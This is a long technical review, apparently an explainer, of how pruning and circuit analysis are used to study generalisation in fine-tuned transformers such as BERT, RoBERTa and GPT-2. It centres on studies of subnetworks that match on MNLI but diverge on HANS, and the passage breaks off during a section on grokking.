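# Pruning and Circuit Analysis as Explanations of How Transformer Language Models Generalise

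## What it means to explain how a fine-tuned model generalises

Pruning and circuit analysis are two ways to find out which parts of a trained neural network produce a given behaviour. Researchers apply both to transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, partly in the hope of explaining generalisation, which is how a model behaves on inputs unlike those it learned from. Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict words in a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller set of examples of one task. Much of the work below uses BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. It is small by present standards, so a university group can fine-tune it a hundred times and compare the results.

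### Equal scores, unequal behaviour

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference. Each pair has a premise and a hypothesis, and the task is to determine whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For instance, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". All the copies started from the same pretrained weights. They differed only in the order of the training examples and in the initial weights of the small classifier on top, both of which depended on a random seed. On unseen MNLI pairs, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average.

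The hundred copies scored very differently on HANS, a test that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* to expose models that rely on shortcuts. For example, the premise "The doctor advised the president" does not entail the hypothesis "The president advised the doctor", although the two contain the same words. A model that answers "entailment" whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis will get this pair wrong. On swaps of this kind, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, where guessing would give 50%. On another kind of pair, such as the premise "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and the hypothesis "The doctors saw the manager", their accuracy ranged from 4% to 76%.

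Such a shortcut rule is called a heuristic. HANS targets the word-overlap heuristic and two narrower versions of it. Under the first, a premise entails any unbroken run of its own words. Under the second, it entails any complete grammatical phrase inside it. For each heuristic, HANS has five sentence templates on which the heuristic gives the right answer and five on which it fails, with 1,000 examples per template. Training on MNLI does little to discourage these heuristics. Its training set has 2,158 examples that support the word-overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could classify them correctly with a second shortcut, "negation on one side means contradiction".

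Accuracy on unseen MNLI pairs is in-distribution accuracy, because the test pairs come from the same kind of data as the training pairs. HANS measures out-of-distribution accuracy, because its sentences differ systematically from the training data. The gap between the two was still large in *UNMASK* (2026), a study of shortcuts in text classifiers. BERT-base with ordinary fine-tuning averaged 84.6% on MNLI and 9.5% on the HANS pairs where word overlap misleads, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points on the HANS figure.

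McCoy and colleagues suspected that the hundred copies would have varied even more if their pretraining had also differed. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, offer the best evidence so far that pretraining matters in this way, though in an artificial setting. They pretrained 278 small transformers, identical except for the seed, on statements about the geometry of cities. They then fine-tuned each on a new task, finding the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning question, the four cities were either all from the Americas or all from the rest of the world, while the out-of-distribution test mixed the two. Final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another and median in-distribution accuracy was 0.89, yet accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. They also fine-tuned seven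 of the pretrained models with fourteen seeds each, and found that the fine-tuning seed mostly mattered much less than the pretraining seed.

In a follow-up experiment, Yang and Park trained two models that generalised badly to imitate one that generalised well. Copying the good model's outputs on pretraining text left accuracy on the mixed questions at about 0.07. Copying its internal activations at one layer raised accuracy to 0.28 in one model and 0.27 in the other. So the models differed in a way that barely showed in their behaviour on familiar text, which is a reason to examine their internals.

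Other evidence also suggests that fine-tuned models arrive at different strategies. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues found that the models fall into clusters, one of which ignores word order on unfamiliar MNLI-type data while another follows syntactic heuristics. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) found comparable differences between parts of a single BERT model. These findings do not yet explain what a model that scores 66% on the swaps does differently with "doctor" and "president" from a model that scores 0%.

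### The parts, and three ways to remove one

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each token position, called the residual stream. BERT-base has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads and one MLP layer (a feed-forward network). Attention heads copy information between token positions, and MLP layers process each position separately. In the swap example, a head could carry information from "doctor" in the premise to "doctor" in the hypothesis, while an MLP layer could only use information already at its position. Every component reads from the residual stream and adds its output back, so a head in layer 2 can directly affect a head in layer 9.

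That additive design makes it easy to switch a component off, a step that researchers call ablation. Write $a_c(x)$ for the output of component $c$ on input $x$, and give each component a switch $m_c$ that is 1 to keep it and 0 to remove it. The modified model uses

$$\hat a_c(x) = m_c\,a_c(x) + (1-m_c)\,r_c$$

in place of $a_c(x)$. The full list of switches is a mask, and the components that it keeps, with their weights unchanged, form a subnetwork. The equation leaves open what to put in for $r_c$. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over some dataset. Resample ablation uses its output on a different input, often one that resembles the original but has another correct answer.

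The choice of ablation method can change which connections count as part of a mechanism. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) illustrates this with a tiny transformer that was compiled from a program instead of trained. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are an "x". One of its attention heads needs to know the position of each token, and it gets this information from the input over a single connection. The position information is the same for every input, so resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy and the model works as before. Zero ablation removes the information, and the model fails. The connection belongs to the mechanism if working out the position is part of the task, and researchers decide whether it is when they choose the ablation method, before the experiment begins.

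A second problem is that the replacement value can also do damage. Later components have only ever received certain kinds of activation, and a vector of zeros may be unlike any of them. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports this objection to both zeros and averages as a reason to prefer values from another real input. Miller and colleagues view averages more favourably, grouping them with resampling as the more principled options. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) casts doubt on zeros, averages and resampling by searching for the constant that harms the model least. The usual methods typically did far more damage than this constant, so most of the damage they measured came from the inserted value rather than the loss of information. A large drop in performance after ablation is therefore weaker evidence of a component's importance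 than it appears.

### Faithfulness, sufficiency and necessity

Faithfulness is how closely a subnetwork reproduces the full model's behaviour on a stated set of inputs. There is no single scale for it. Bhaskar and colleagues count a subnetwork as faithful if its accuracy is within 3% of the full model's. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the two sets of output probabilities and is zero only when they match:

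$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{model}}\,\|\,p_{\text{circuit}}) = \sum_y p_{\text{model}}(y)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{model}}(y)}{p_{\text{circuit}}(y)}$$

Equal accuracy is the looser standard, since two classifiers can both score 84% and be wrong about different pairs. But the stated set of inputs matters more than the choice of measure. A subnetwork can be faithful on MNLI and unfaithful on HANS, for the same reason that two copies of BERT can agree on MNLI and disagree on HANS.

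Faithfulness is close to sufficiency. A part of a model is sufficient if it can do the task with everything else ablated, and necessary if the model fails without it. An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a model has to detect the swap of "doctor" and "president". Head A signals when the two sentences have different subjects, and head B signals when they have different objects. A later MLP layer answers "not entailed" if it receives either signal. Head A and the MLP layer are together sufficient, because they still detect the swap when everything else is ablated. Head A is not necessary, because without it the MLP layer still receives head B's signal. If the MLP layer instead needed both signals to answer "not entailed", head A would be necessary, but head A and the MLP layer would no longer be sufficient.

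Real models may contain both arrangements, and a different common search method fails on each. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes these failures in activation patching, in which researchers replace a component's output on one input with its output on a contrasting input and measure the effect on the answer. If they corrupt one component at a time in an otherwise intact model, they miss both heads in the either-signal case, because each head can compensate for the other. If they restore one component at a time in an otherwise corrupted model, they miss both heads in the both-signals case. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds another arrangement, in which the contributions sum, so losing one weakens the effect without abolishing it.

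Ideally, a circuit would be complete, meaning that it includes every component, even a backup, that affects the behaviour under some combination of ablations. Chang and Bergen (2025) point out in *Bigram Subnetworks* that a complete circuit is both sufficient and necessary, but a full check requires testing every subset of components. BERT-base's 144 attention heads alone have about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets. In practice, researchers settle for the weaker tests of sufficiency and necessity.

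A test of necessity also needs a control, because removing almost anything from a network does some harm. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared ablating a task's circuit with ablating a random set of components of the same size and type. Across six tasks and five language models, ablating circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers did more harm than the random ablation in most cases. But ablating the circuit for a *different* task did nearly as much harm as ablating the task's own. The difference was 0.7 percentage points of accuracy with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. Components like these are necessary for a task such as addition, but not very specific to it.

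### Removing parts and tracing connections

Pruning starts from the whole model and asks which parts can go. Engineers developed it to make networks smaller and faster; as a research tool it usually means learning a mask while the weights stay frozen. An on/off switch has no slope for an optimiser to follow, so the usual trick is to let each $m_c$ take values between 0 and 1 during the search and to force it to one end or the other by the finish. The search minimises a sum of the form

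$$\text{mismatch with the target behaviour} \;+\; \lambda \times \text{share of parts kept}$$

where a larger $\lambda$ gives a sparser subnetwork. The target is a choice too. It may be the full model's own outputs, the correct answers, or some simpler behaviour that the researcher has in mind.

Circuit analysis studies what a model's parts compute and how they connect. It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are components, with an edge wherever one component reads another's output. A circuit is a subgraph that reproduces the behaviour, ideally with an explanation of what each node does. Researchers typically begin at the output, use activation patching to find which incoming edges matter, and then repeat the step for the components those edges come from. For the swap, they would want to learn that one head matches repeated words, another carries grammatical roles, and a third combines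 the two.

Pruning is fast and runs on a whole dataset of varied sentences, but it only identifies which parts survive, without describing what they do. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own subnetworks. Circuit analysis can show what the parts do, but the contrasting inputs needed for patching are easiest to write for narrow, template-like tasks. The two methods also overlap, since a pruning mask over edges is already a candidate circuit.

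### Existence, use and mechanism

Papers report both kinds of result in similar language ("we find a subnetwork that does X"), which can cover three different claims. The weakest is that a subnetwork with some behaviour exists. A stronger claim is that the full model uses that subnetwork, and the strongest is that we know how it works.

A network can contain a good subnetwork even if it was never trained. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) took image-recognition networks with random weights and searched for good subnetworks without training any weights. Inside a random Wide ResNet-50 they found one that matched the accuracy of a trained ResNet-34, a standard image classifier, on the large ImageNet dataset. They explain this by counting. If a given subnetwork has a tiny probability $q$ of being good enough, the chance that none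 of $S$ subnetworks is good enough is roughly $(1-q)^S$, and $S$ grows so fast with the size of the network that this chance goes to zero. The search built the classifier by selecting which weights to keep, and the random network had not been using that subnetwork for anything.

The same thing happens in language models. Chang and Bergen searched for subnetworks that predict the next token from the current token alone, and measured how closely their predictions correlated with the real statistics of such token pairs. The best subnetwork in the trained Pythia 1B reached a correlation of 0.987. They then randomised all the weights except those that translate between tokens and vectors, searched again, and got 0.986. This problem is more serious when the mask has more freedom. A mask over a billion individual weights can produce behaviour that the model never had, while a mask over BERT's heads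 and MLP layers has far fewer ways to do this.

To show that a model uses a subnetwork, researchers have to intervene on the full model. Chang and Bergen removed a sparse version of their subnetwork, containing only 0.17% of the weights outside the token embeddings, from the trained Pythia 1B. The model's predictions got drastically worse, while removing a random subnetwork of the same size and layout did almost nothing. This is good evidence that the model depends on those weights. Chang and Bergen do not claim that the model makes a word-pair prediction as an intermediate step and then refines it, and the result is not evidence for that, because the model could rely on the weights for something other than the behaviour they show in isolation.

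A claim about mechanism must also specify what each part computes, in enough detail that it could be proved wrong. For a copy of BERT that gets 66% of the swaps right, it would identify where the model represents who advised whom, how that information reaches the final classifier, and which swaps should fall in the 34% it gets wrong, and why. It should also predict how the model's classification of a particular sentence pair changes when someone edits one of those signals. Because the puzzle is a difference between models, the account would also have to establish whether the copy that scores 0% lacks the parts that track grammatical roles, or has them but lets word overlap outweigh them.

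## Fine-tuned BERT: subnetworks that agree on familiar data and differ on new data

In 2019, two groups found that they could remove many attention heads from a trained transformer with little loss of performance, but neither tested the smaller models on sentences where a shortcut fails. In 2024, Bhaskar and colleagues did this for BERT and found that subnetworks with almost the same accuracy on MNLI behaved very differently on HANS.

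### How many heads a trained model needs

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed attention heads from an English-to-French translation model and a BERT-base model fine-tuned on MNLI by setting the heads' outputs to zero, without retraining. Removing a single head rarely mattered. Only 8 of the 96 self-attention heads in the translation model's encoder made a statistically significant difference when removed, and for 4 of those 8, removal improved the translations. In BERT, they could remove all but the best head from any one layer, leaving the other layers intact, without significantly changing accuracy.

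They then removed heads from all layers at once. Testing every combination was out of the question, so they ranked the heads by how strongly the loss $\mathcal{L}$, the model's error on an example, responds to a small change in each head's switch $m_h$:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial m_h}\right|$$

With the lowest-ranked heads removed first, BERT could lose 40% of its heads, and the translation model 20%, before performance noticeably fell. Beyond that, it fell sharply. So although most heads can be removed individually, they can't all be removed together, as one would expect if some heads can cover for others.

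Michel and colleagues knew that these results might hold only for the test sets they had used, so they repeated the single-head removals on MNLI's "mismatched" test set, which draws on other genres of text. The effects on the two sets had a correlation above 0.5, which they thought suggested that the most important heads are important universally. The evidence doesn't support so broad a claim, because a change of genre need not make word overlap a worse shortcut. A head that tracks grammatical roles could therefore look dispensable on both test sets.

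In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), Voita, Talbot and colleagues used training to choose which heads to remove, instead of ranking them. Their English-to-Russian translation model had 48 heads in its encoder, the half that processes the source sentence. They measured quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. With only ten encoder heads, the model stayed within 0.15 points of the full model on the standard WMT data. On film subtitles, keeping only four encoder heads lowered the score by 0.25 points from the full model's 32.4. The remaining heads tended to have a recognisable role, such as attending to the neighbouring word, linking a verb to its subject or object, or picking out the rarest word in the sentence.

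However, Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder's weights while they pruned it, and heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations as well. What the four remaining heads do is therefore a poor guide to what they did before pruning.

### Learning a mask for BERT

Bhaskar and colleagues avoided this problem by freezing the weights after fine-tuning BERT-base on MNLI for five passes through the training data. They then trained only a mask with 156 switches, one for each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers. Switching off a component replaces its output with its average output over the training data (mean ablation).

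As usual in mask learning, the switches can take values between 0 and 1 during the search. But if a switch can rest at 0.4, the search may end with a model in which many components are turned down and few are actually gone. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, solved this with the hard concrete distribution, which Bhaskar and colleagues adopted. Each switch becomes a random variable, with a fresh value at each training step. The search adjusts a single number per switch, $\log\alpha$, which makes high or low values more likely. To draw a value for a switch $m$, one computes

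$$u \sim U(0,1), \qquad s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \log \alpha}{\beta}\right),$$

$$\bar s = 1.2\,s - 0.1, \qquad m = \min(1, \max(0, \bar s)).$$

Here $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $\log u - \log(1-u)$ turns it into noise that is equally likely to be positive or negative. Without the logarithms, the noise would be the ratio $u/(1-u)$, which is never negative and so could only push a switch towards "on". The sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and the constant $\beta$ controls how tightly the values crowd towards the two ends. The next step stretches this range to run from −0.1 to 1.1, and the last step sets values below 0 to exactly 0 and values above 1 to exactly 1.

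Louizos and colleagues set $\beta$ to 2/3. A switch with $\log\alpha = 0$ is then exactly 0 in about 17% of draws, exactly 1 in another 17%, and in between in the rest. With $\log\alpha = 3$, it is exactly 1 in 80% of draws and exactly 0 in only 1%. A component can therefore be completely absent during the search, and the model's performance without it affects the next adjustment. For these settings, the probability that a switch is not 0 is $\sigma(\log\alpha + 1.6)$. This is differentiable, unlike a count of open switches, so gradient descent can optimise the expected size of the subnetwork.

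The search minimises two quantities added together. One is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the full model's predictions and the subnetwork's, so the target is the model's own behaviour and not the correct labels. The other is a penalty that steers the sparsity to a chosen value. A fixed price per component is the obvious penalty, but it gives little control. Xia, Zhong and Chen (2022), in *Structured Pruning Learns Compact and Accurate Models*, reported that a fixed price could lead to models of drastically different sizes, depending on the learning rate and the pruning schedule. They instead used a Lagrangian penalty from *Structured Pruning of Large Language Models* (2019), and Bhaskar and colleagues did the same:

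$$\lambda_1(\hat s - t) + \lambda_2(\hat s - t)^2$$

In this expression, $\hat s$ is the current expected sparsity, $t$ is the target, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are multipliers. The search adjusts the switches to lower the total and the multipliers to raise it. If too few components have been removed, $\hat s - t$ is negative, so $\lambda_1$ falls until removing another component lowers the total even if it reduces accuracy. If too many have been removed, $\lambda_1$ rises and the penalty eventually favours restoring components. For a final sparsity of 50%, the target rose linearly over the first 9,000 steps and then stayed constant for 300 more.

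At the end, a threshold turns each switch into a 0 or 1. Bhaskar and colleagues chose the thresholds that brought the sparsity closest to the target, using 0.5 for a target of 50% and 0.35 for a target of 70%. One run took about 90 minutes on a single graphics processor.

Changing a learning rate by a factor of three could make the pruning procedure unstable. When the learning rate for the multipliers was too low, the procedure pruned almost nothing until the target sparsity reached about 15%, then overshot the target, and accuracy fell. A subnetwork may therefore perform badly because of a poor search as well as the model's limits.

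### Twelve subnetworks from one model

In the main experiment, Bhaskar and colleagues ran the search twelve times on the same fine-tuned BERT with a target sparsity of 50%, changing only the random seed. The seed affects the random draws for the switches, so different runs can produce different masks. Every run kept all the MLP layers, although the search could have removed them, so the subnetworks differ only in their attention heads.

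On MNLI, all twelve subnetworks scored within about 3 points of the full model's 83.3%. For HANS, Bhaskar and colleagues concentrated on the four kinds of misleading pair that the full model handled best. Two target word overlap: subject–object swaps and pairs with a prepositional phrase such as "behind the manager". The other two target the complete-phrase heuristic. In one, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The actor ran", and in the other, "The lawyers believed that the tourists shouted" does not entail "The tourists shouted".

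The full model generalised fairly well to the overlap pairs, scoring 86.7% on the swaps and 73.5% on the prepositional phrases. It scored only 33.0% on the "if" sentences and 33.4% on the "believed" sentences. Among the subnetworks, accuracy varied most on the "if" sentences, from 4.1% to 50.2%.

The subnetworks also did not rank consistently from worst to best across sentence types. The one that scored 50.2% on the "if" sentences scored 19.5% on the swaps, while another scored 18.0% and 41.4% respectively. A third did well on the "if" sentences and badly on the "believed" sentences, although the same heuristic applies to both. If generalisation were a single ability that varied between subnetworks, these scores should have risen and fallen together. It looks more as if separate sets of heads counteract the heuristics in different kinds of sentence, and each search happened to keep some of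 those heads and discard others.

The right answer on all these pairs is "not entailed", so a subnetwork could raise its score just by predicting "entailed" less often. That does not seem to have happened in BERT. HANS also contains pairs for which the heuristics correctly predict "entailed", and on those the subnetworks predicted it about as often as the full model did.

Bhaskar and colleagues describe pruning as sacrificing generalisation to varying degrees. This fits the swaps, where even the subnetwork with 41.4% had less than half the full model's accuracy. But contrary to that description, the best subnetwork on the "if" sentences beat the full model by 17 points. Some of the removed heads must have been contributing to the wrong answer on those sentences, at least in combination with one another.

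The search can find such different subnetworks because its loss compares each one with the full model on MNLI pairs, and word overlap is misleading in few of those pairs. Two masks can match the full model almost equally well on MNLI and still disagree about every swapped sentence in HANS. McCoy and colleagues' hundred copies of BERT differed for much the same reason. The subnetwork search shows only that such subnetworks exist. It gives no evidence that the full model runs one of them on some sentences and another on the rest.

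### Higher sparsity, and a second task

Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the twelve runs with a target of 70%, which leaves fewer than a third of the heads. The subnetworks now behaved largely alike, because almost none of them generalised at all. They answered as the heuristics would on nearly every kind of misleading pair, and did slightly better than the full model on the pairs where the heuristics are right.

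Their MNLI accuracy was still 74% to 76%, a loss of 7 to 9 points, so by the paper's own 3% standard these subnetworks are not faithful to the model even on familiar data. Removing 70% of the parts reduces accuracy moderately on MNLI but eliminates nearly all of it on HANS. A developer who looked only at the MNLI score would see that the model had become somewhat worse, but would miss that it no longer distinguished "the doctor advised the president" from "the president advised the doctor".

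When Bhaskar and colleagues pruned to a range of sparsities, with three seeds each, accuracy on HANS fell fairly steadily, with no sudden drop. They found no subnetwork sparser than 30% that generalised as well as the full model. This argues against the idea that a small, self-contained set of heads handles the difficult sentences and that the search either keeps or loses the whole set. A small subnetwork that generalises well could still exist, because the search selected for agreement on MNLI and not for generalisation.

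The second task was paraphrase detection on QQP, a dataset of question pairs from the website Quora. The model has to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, and word overlap is again a useful shortcut. The shortcut fails on PAWS pairs such as "How are noble gases stable?" and "How are stable gases noble?", which share the same words but differ in meaning. Bhaskar and colleagues used the 8,696 PAWS pairs whose questions are not equivalent. At 30% sparsity, the subnetworks stayed within 2 to 3 points of the full model on QQP, but their scores on PAWS differed from one another. At 60% sparsity, they showed almost no generalisation.

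The pattern is the same as on MNLI and HANS, but the evidence is weaker. The full model got 91.2% of QQP right but only 14.8% of these PAWS pairs. Because it already generalised so poorly, its subnetworks could not do much worse. Bhaskar and colleagues also describe the effect as smaller.

### RoBERTa and GPT-2

RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with improved pretraining, gives a cleaner test because the full model does well on HANS. The table shows the accuracy (%) of the full model and of twelve subnetworks at 50% sparsity.

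| Test | Full RoBERTa | Lowest subnetwork | Highest subnetwork | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 87.5 | 84.1 | 85.8 | 84.9 |
| Subject–object swaps | 99.4 | 46.0 | 87.0 | 67.4 |
| Prepositional phrases | 93.2 | 52.2 | 86.4 | 69.1 |
| "If" sentences | 83.1 | 45.6 | 79.8 | 62.2 |
| "Believed" sentences | 72.6 | 42.3 | 75.6 | 60.4 |

The standard deviation was 0.4 points on MNLI and between 8.9 and 12.2 points on the HANS pairs. A model that gets nearly every swap right therefore contains subnetworks that get more than half of them wrong but lose only about 3 points on MNLI. Pruning also hurt RoBERTa less than BERT. RoBERTa's worst subnetworks at this sparsity still got more than 40% of each kind of pair right, whereas some of BERT's scored close to zero on the "if" sentences.

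Unlike BERT and RoBERTa, GPT-2 processes text strictly from left to right and was trained to predict the next token. The smallest version, with 117 million parameters, generalised poorly to HANS after fine-tuning on MNLI. Among the kinds of pair on which the heuristics fail, it scored above 30% only on the "if" sentences. Its accuracy also began to fall late in fine-tuning on some kinds of pair where the heuristics are right, so Bhaskar and colleagues tracked two of those as well. In one, the hypothesis leaves off a relative clause that ends the premise. In the other, it repeats a clause that the premise introduces with "since". The correct label for both is "entailed".

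| Test | Full GPT-2 | Mean at 40% sparsity (range) | Mean at 60% sparsity (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 82.0 | 79.4 (78.7–80.3) | 75.5 (74.3–76.9) |
| "If" sentences (not entailed) | 47.4 | 26.9 (17.8–36.3) | 33.9 (16.8–51.9) |
| Relative clauses (entailed) | 100.0 | 98.1 (96.4–99.7) | 85.3 (66.3–97.8) |
| "Since" sentences (entailed) | 88.8 | 92.0 (85.0–98.6) | 79.9 (57.9–92.0) |

In GPT-2, average accuracy on the "if" sentences rose by 7 points between 40% and 60% sparsity, whereas in BERT it fell. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 may have learned heuristics for spotting both contradiction and entailment, and that the sparser subnetworks retain more of the contradiction heuristics.

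The 7-point rise could be due to chance, since it is less than two standard errors, given twelve subnetworks per level and standard deviations of 5.8 and 12.2 points. Both averages are also below the full model's 47.4%, so pruning still lowered accuracy on average. The drops on the two entailment tests are less likely to be due to chance, at more than three standard errors each. All three changes would occur if the sparser subnetworks predicted "not entailed" more often whatever the sentence. That would raise the score on the "if" sentences and lower it on the other two, without any improvement in how the subnetworks treat the word "if". For GPT-2, accuracy on the misleading pairs alone is therefore a poor measure of generalisation. Bhaskar and colleagues also warn that models with seven billion parameters or more might behave differently from all three of these models.

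### Whether sparser subnetworks must generalise worse

Other experiments on BERT have had mixed results. Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, found the same kind of damage as Bhaskar and colleagues. Their compressed models scored about as well as the originals on familiar data but significantly worse out of distribution. The errors were concentrated on examples that can't be solved with shortcuts.

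Liu, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *A Win-win Deal*, found something closer to the reverse. They also froze a fine-tuned BERT and learned a mask, and they could remove up to 70% of the weights while keeping at least 95% of the model's performance on familiar data. Yet performance on HANS and PAWS rose slightly. It rose further when they changed the training loss to discourage shortcuts. For this they trained a simple linear classifier that saw only how far the words of the two sentences overlap. While learning the mask, they combined its predicted probabilities $p_b$ with the main model's probabilities $p_m$:

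$$\mathcal{L} = -\,y \cdot \log \operatorname{softmax}(\log p_m + \log p_b)$$

where $y$ marks the correct label. If overlap alone gives the right answer, the combined prediction is already good and the pair has little influence on the mask. The pairs that overlap gets wrong have much more. With this loss, Liu and colleagues found subnetworks that generalised better than the full model at sparsities from 20% to 70%, though not at 90%.

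The percentages in the two studies measure different things. Liu and colleagues had a switch for each of about 84 million weights, so a mask that removes 70% of the weights can leave every attention head partly working. Bhaskar and colleagues had 156 switches, and at 70% most heads were gone entirely. Liu and colleagues also trained their masks to give the correct labels, while Bhaskar and colleagues trained theirs to imitate the full model, including its shortcuts. With so many switches, Liu and colleagues' search may have created the better behaviour instead of finding it, as happened in Ramanujan and colleagues' random networks. Liu and colleagues' result still disproves the rule that a sparser BERT subnetwork must generalise worse. Bhaskar and colleagues found a narrower pattern that applies to removing whole heads in a search for agreement on familiar data.

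A collapse in accuracy also leaves unclear how much a subnetwork has lost. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied this by removing half the weights of Qwen3-8B, a much larger and more recent model than BERT. They asked each question both as multiple choice and as an open question, and selected those that the intact model had answered correctly both ways. On 12% of these in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali, the pruned model still picked the right option from a list but no longer produced the answer to the open question. In these cases, the first token of the right answer typically ranked third or fourth among the model's candidates. When Wen and colleagues sampled ten answers instead of taking the most probable one, the right answer appeared for 56.3% of questions, compared with 57.0% before pruning. Pruning had mostly made the right answers less likely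 to be produced and seldom removed them entirely, although smaller Qwen models more often failed in both formats.

Something similar could be true of BERT. HANS accuracy depends only on which label gets the highest probability. A subnetwork that labels a swapped sentence "entailed" might still give that label a lower probability than it does for a pair that is actually entailed. In that case, information about who advised whom would still reach the classifier but be outweighed by word overlap. The accuracies that Bhaskar and colleagues report cannot distinguish such a subnetwork from one that has lost the information.

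### Fewer heads and less memorisation

In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro removed attention heads from three language models. The models then recited much less of their training data, while their scores on a standard benchmark held steady or improved. People often treat memorisation as the opposite of generalisation, so this could look like evidence that sparser models generalise better rather than worse.

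The models were GPT-2-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and two from the Pythia family, with 2.8 and 6.9 billion. None was fine-tuned for a task. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro counted a passage from the training data as memorised if the model, given its first $k$ tokens, continued with exactly the next $k$. They then froze the weights and learned an on/off switch for each head by minimising

$$\max(0,\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{pruned}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}) + \lambda \sum_h \sigma(\alpha_h)$$

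where $\mathcal{L}$ is the error in predicting the next token of a text and $\alpha_h$ is the learned setting of head $h$'s switch. The first term is zero as long as the pruned model predicts the text at least as well as the full one, so any head that does not help with this is worth removing.

When the search used text from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, it removed 729 of GPT-2-XL's 1,200 heads. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 10.08 to 9.16 on other text from the same collection. The number of memorised passages, with $k = 32$, fell from 5,540 to 473. In the two Pythia models, the search removed a little over a third of the heads, and the number of memorised passages fell from 20,000 to 2,875 in the smaller model and 3,500 in the larger. A search that used LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, removed fewer heads and reduced memorisation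 less.

The choice of heads mattered for keeping the model usable. Removing 729 heads at random from GPT-2-XL left even fewer memorised passages, 330 on average, but raised perplexity to 146.82. (The paper lists the same memorisation counts for removing 558 heads at random, so one of the two sets of figures is probably wrong.) *Pruning as a Defense* (2025) had already reported that pruning reduces memorisation, but in that study pruning the attention layers noticeably raised perplexity.

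Small drops in per-token accuracy can also greatly reduce exact recitation. If a pruned model still chose the right token 95% of the time, with independent errors, it would get 32 in a row right only about 19% of the time. The models' confidence fell in a way that fits this. In the intact GPT-2-XL, the gap between the scores of the two most likely next tokens averaged 7.68 on memorised passages and 2.02 on other text. After pruning, the gaps were 3.86 and 1.76. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro say this evidence is correlational, and that training data may still be recoverable by other means, such as longer prompts.

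This is consistent with the results on BERT, because a model can recite less without generalising better. For example, it can lose the ability to reproduce a Web page word for word without gaining any ability to tell who advised whom. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro report each pruned model's language-modelling score only on the benchmark that guided its pruning. Like the BERT subnetworks before they were tested on HANS, the pruned GPT-2-XL does well on the kind of data used to choose which heads to keep, but its behaviour on systematically different text is unknown.

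In both experiments, the search preserved the behaviour that its loss measured, while a behaviour that the loss barely measured declined. BERT became worse at handling misleading sentences, which hardly occur in MNLI, and GPT-2-XL became worse at reciting particular training passages, an ability that contributes little to predicting unrelated Wikipedia articles. The results would conflict only if a model kept or improved its accuracy on a test like HANS after a search that used only familiar data had removed most of its heads. Bhaskar and colleagues looked for such a model among their BERT subnetworks at 70% sparsity and did not find one.

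## Competing subnetworks or a shared core of attention heads

After finding subnetworks in one fine-tuned BERT that agreed on MNLI but disagreed on HANS, Bhaskar and colleagues studied how these subnetworks relate to one another. Under the competing-subnetworks explanation, fine-tuning may build several separate solutions, and the model generalises if a good one comes to dominate. Alternatively, the subnetworks might share the same central attention heads and differ only in the rest. The competing-subnetworks explanation comes from research on grokking, a sudden rise in accuracy on unseen data long after a network has fitted its training data.

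### A small subnetwork takes over during grokking

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, studied grokking on a task called sparse parity. Each input is a list of 40 numbers, all either +1 or −1. Only three positions matter, and the network has to discover which ones from examples. The correct answer is the product of the numbers in those positions:

$$y = x_a\,x_b\,x_c$$

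The answer is therefore −1 if one or three of the numbers are −1, and +1 otherwise. Knowing only one or two of the numbers doesn't help predict the answer, so the network has to find all three positions together. With only 1,000 training examples and 37 irrelevant positions, the network can also memorise the answers.

The network was much simpler than a transformer. It had a single hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, and its prediction was the sign of

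$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{1000} u_i\,\max(0,\;w_i\cdot x+b_i).$$

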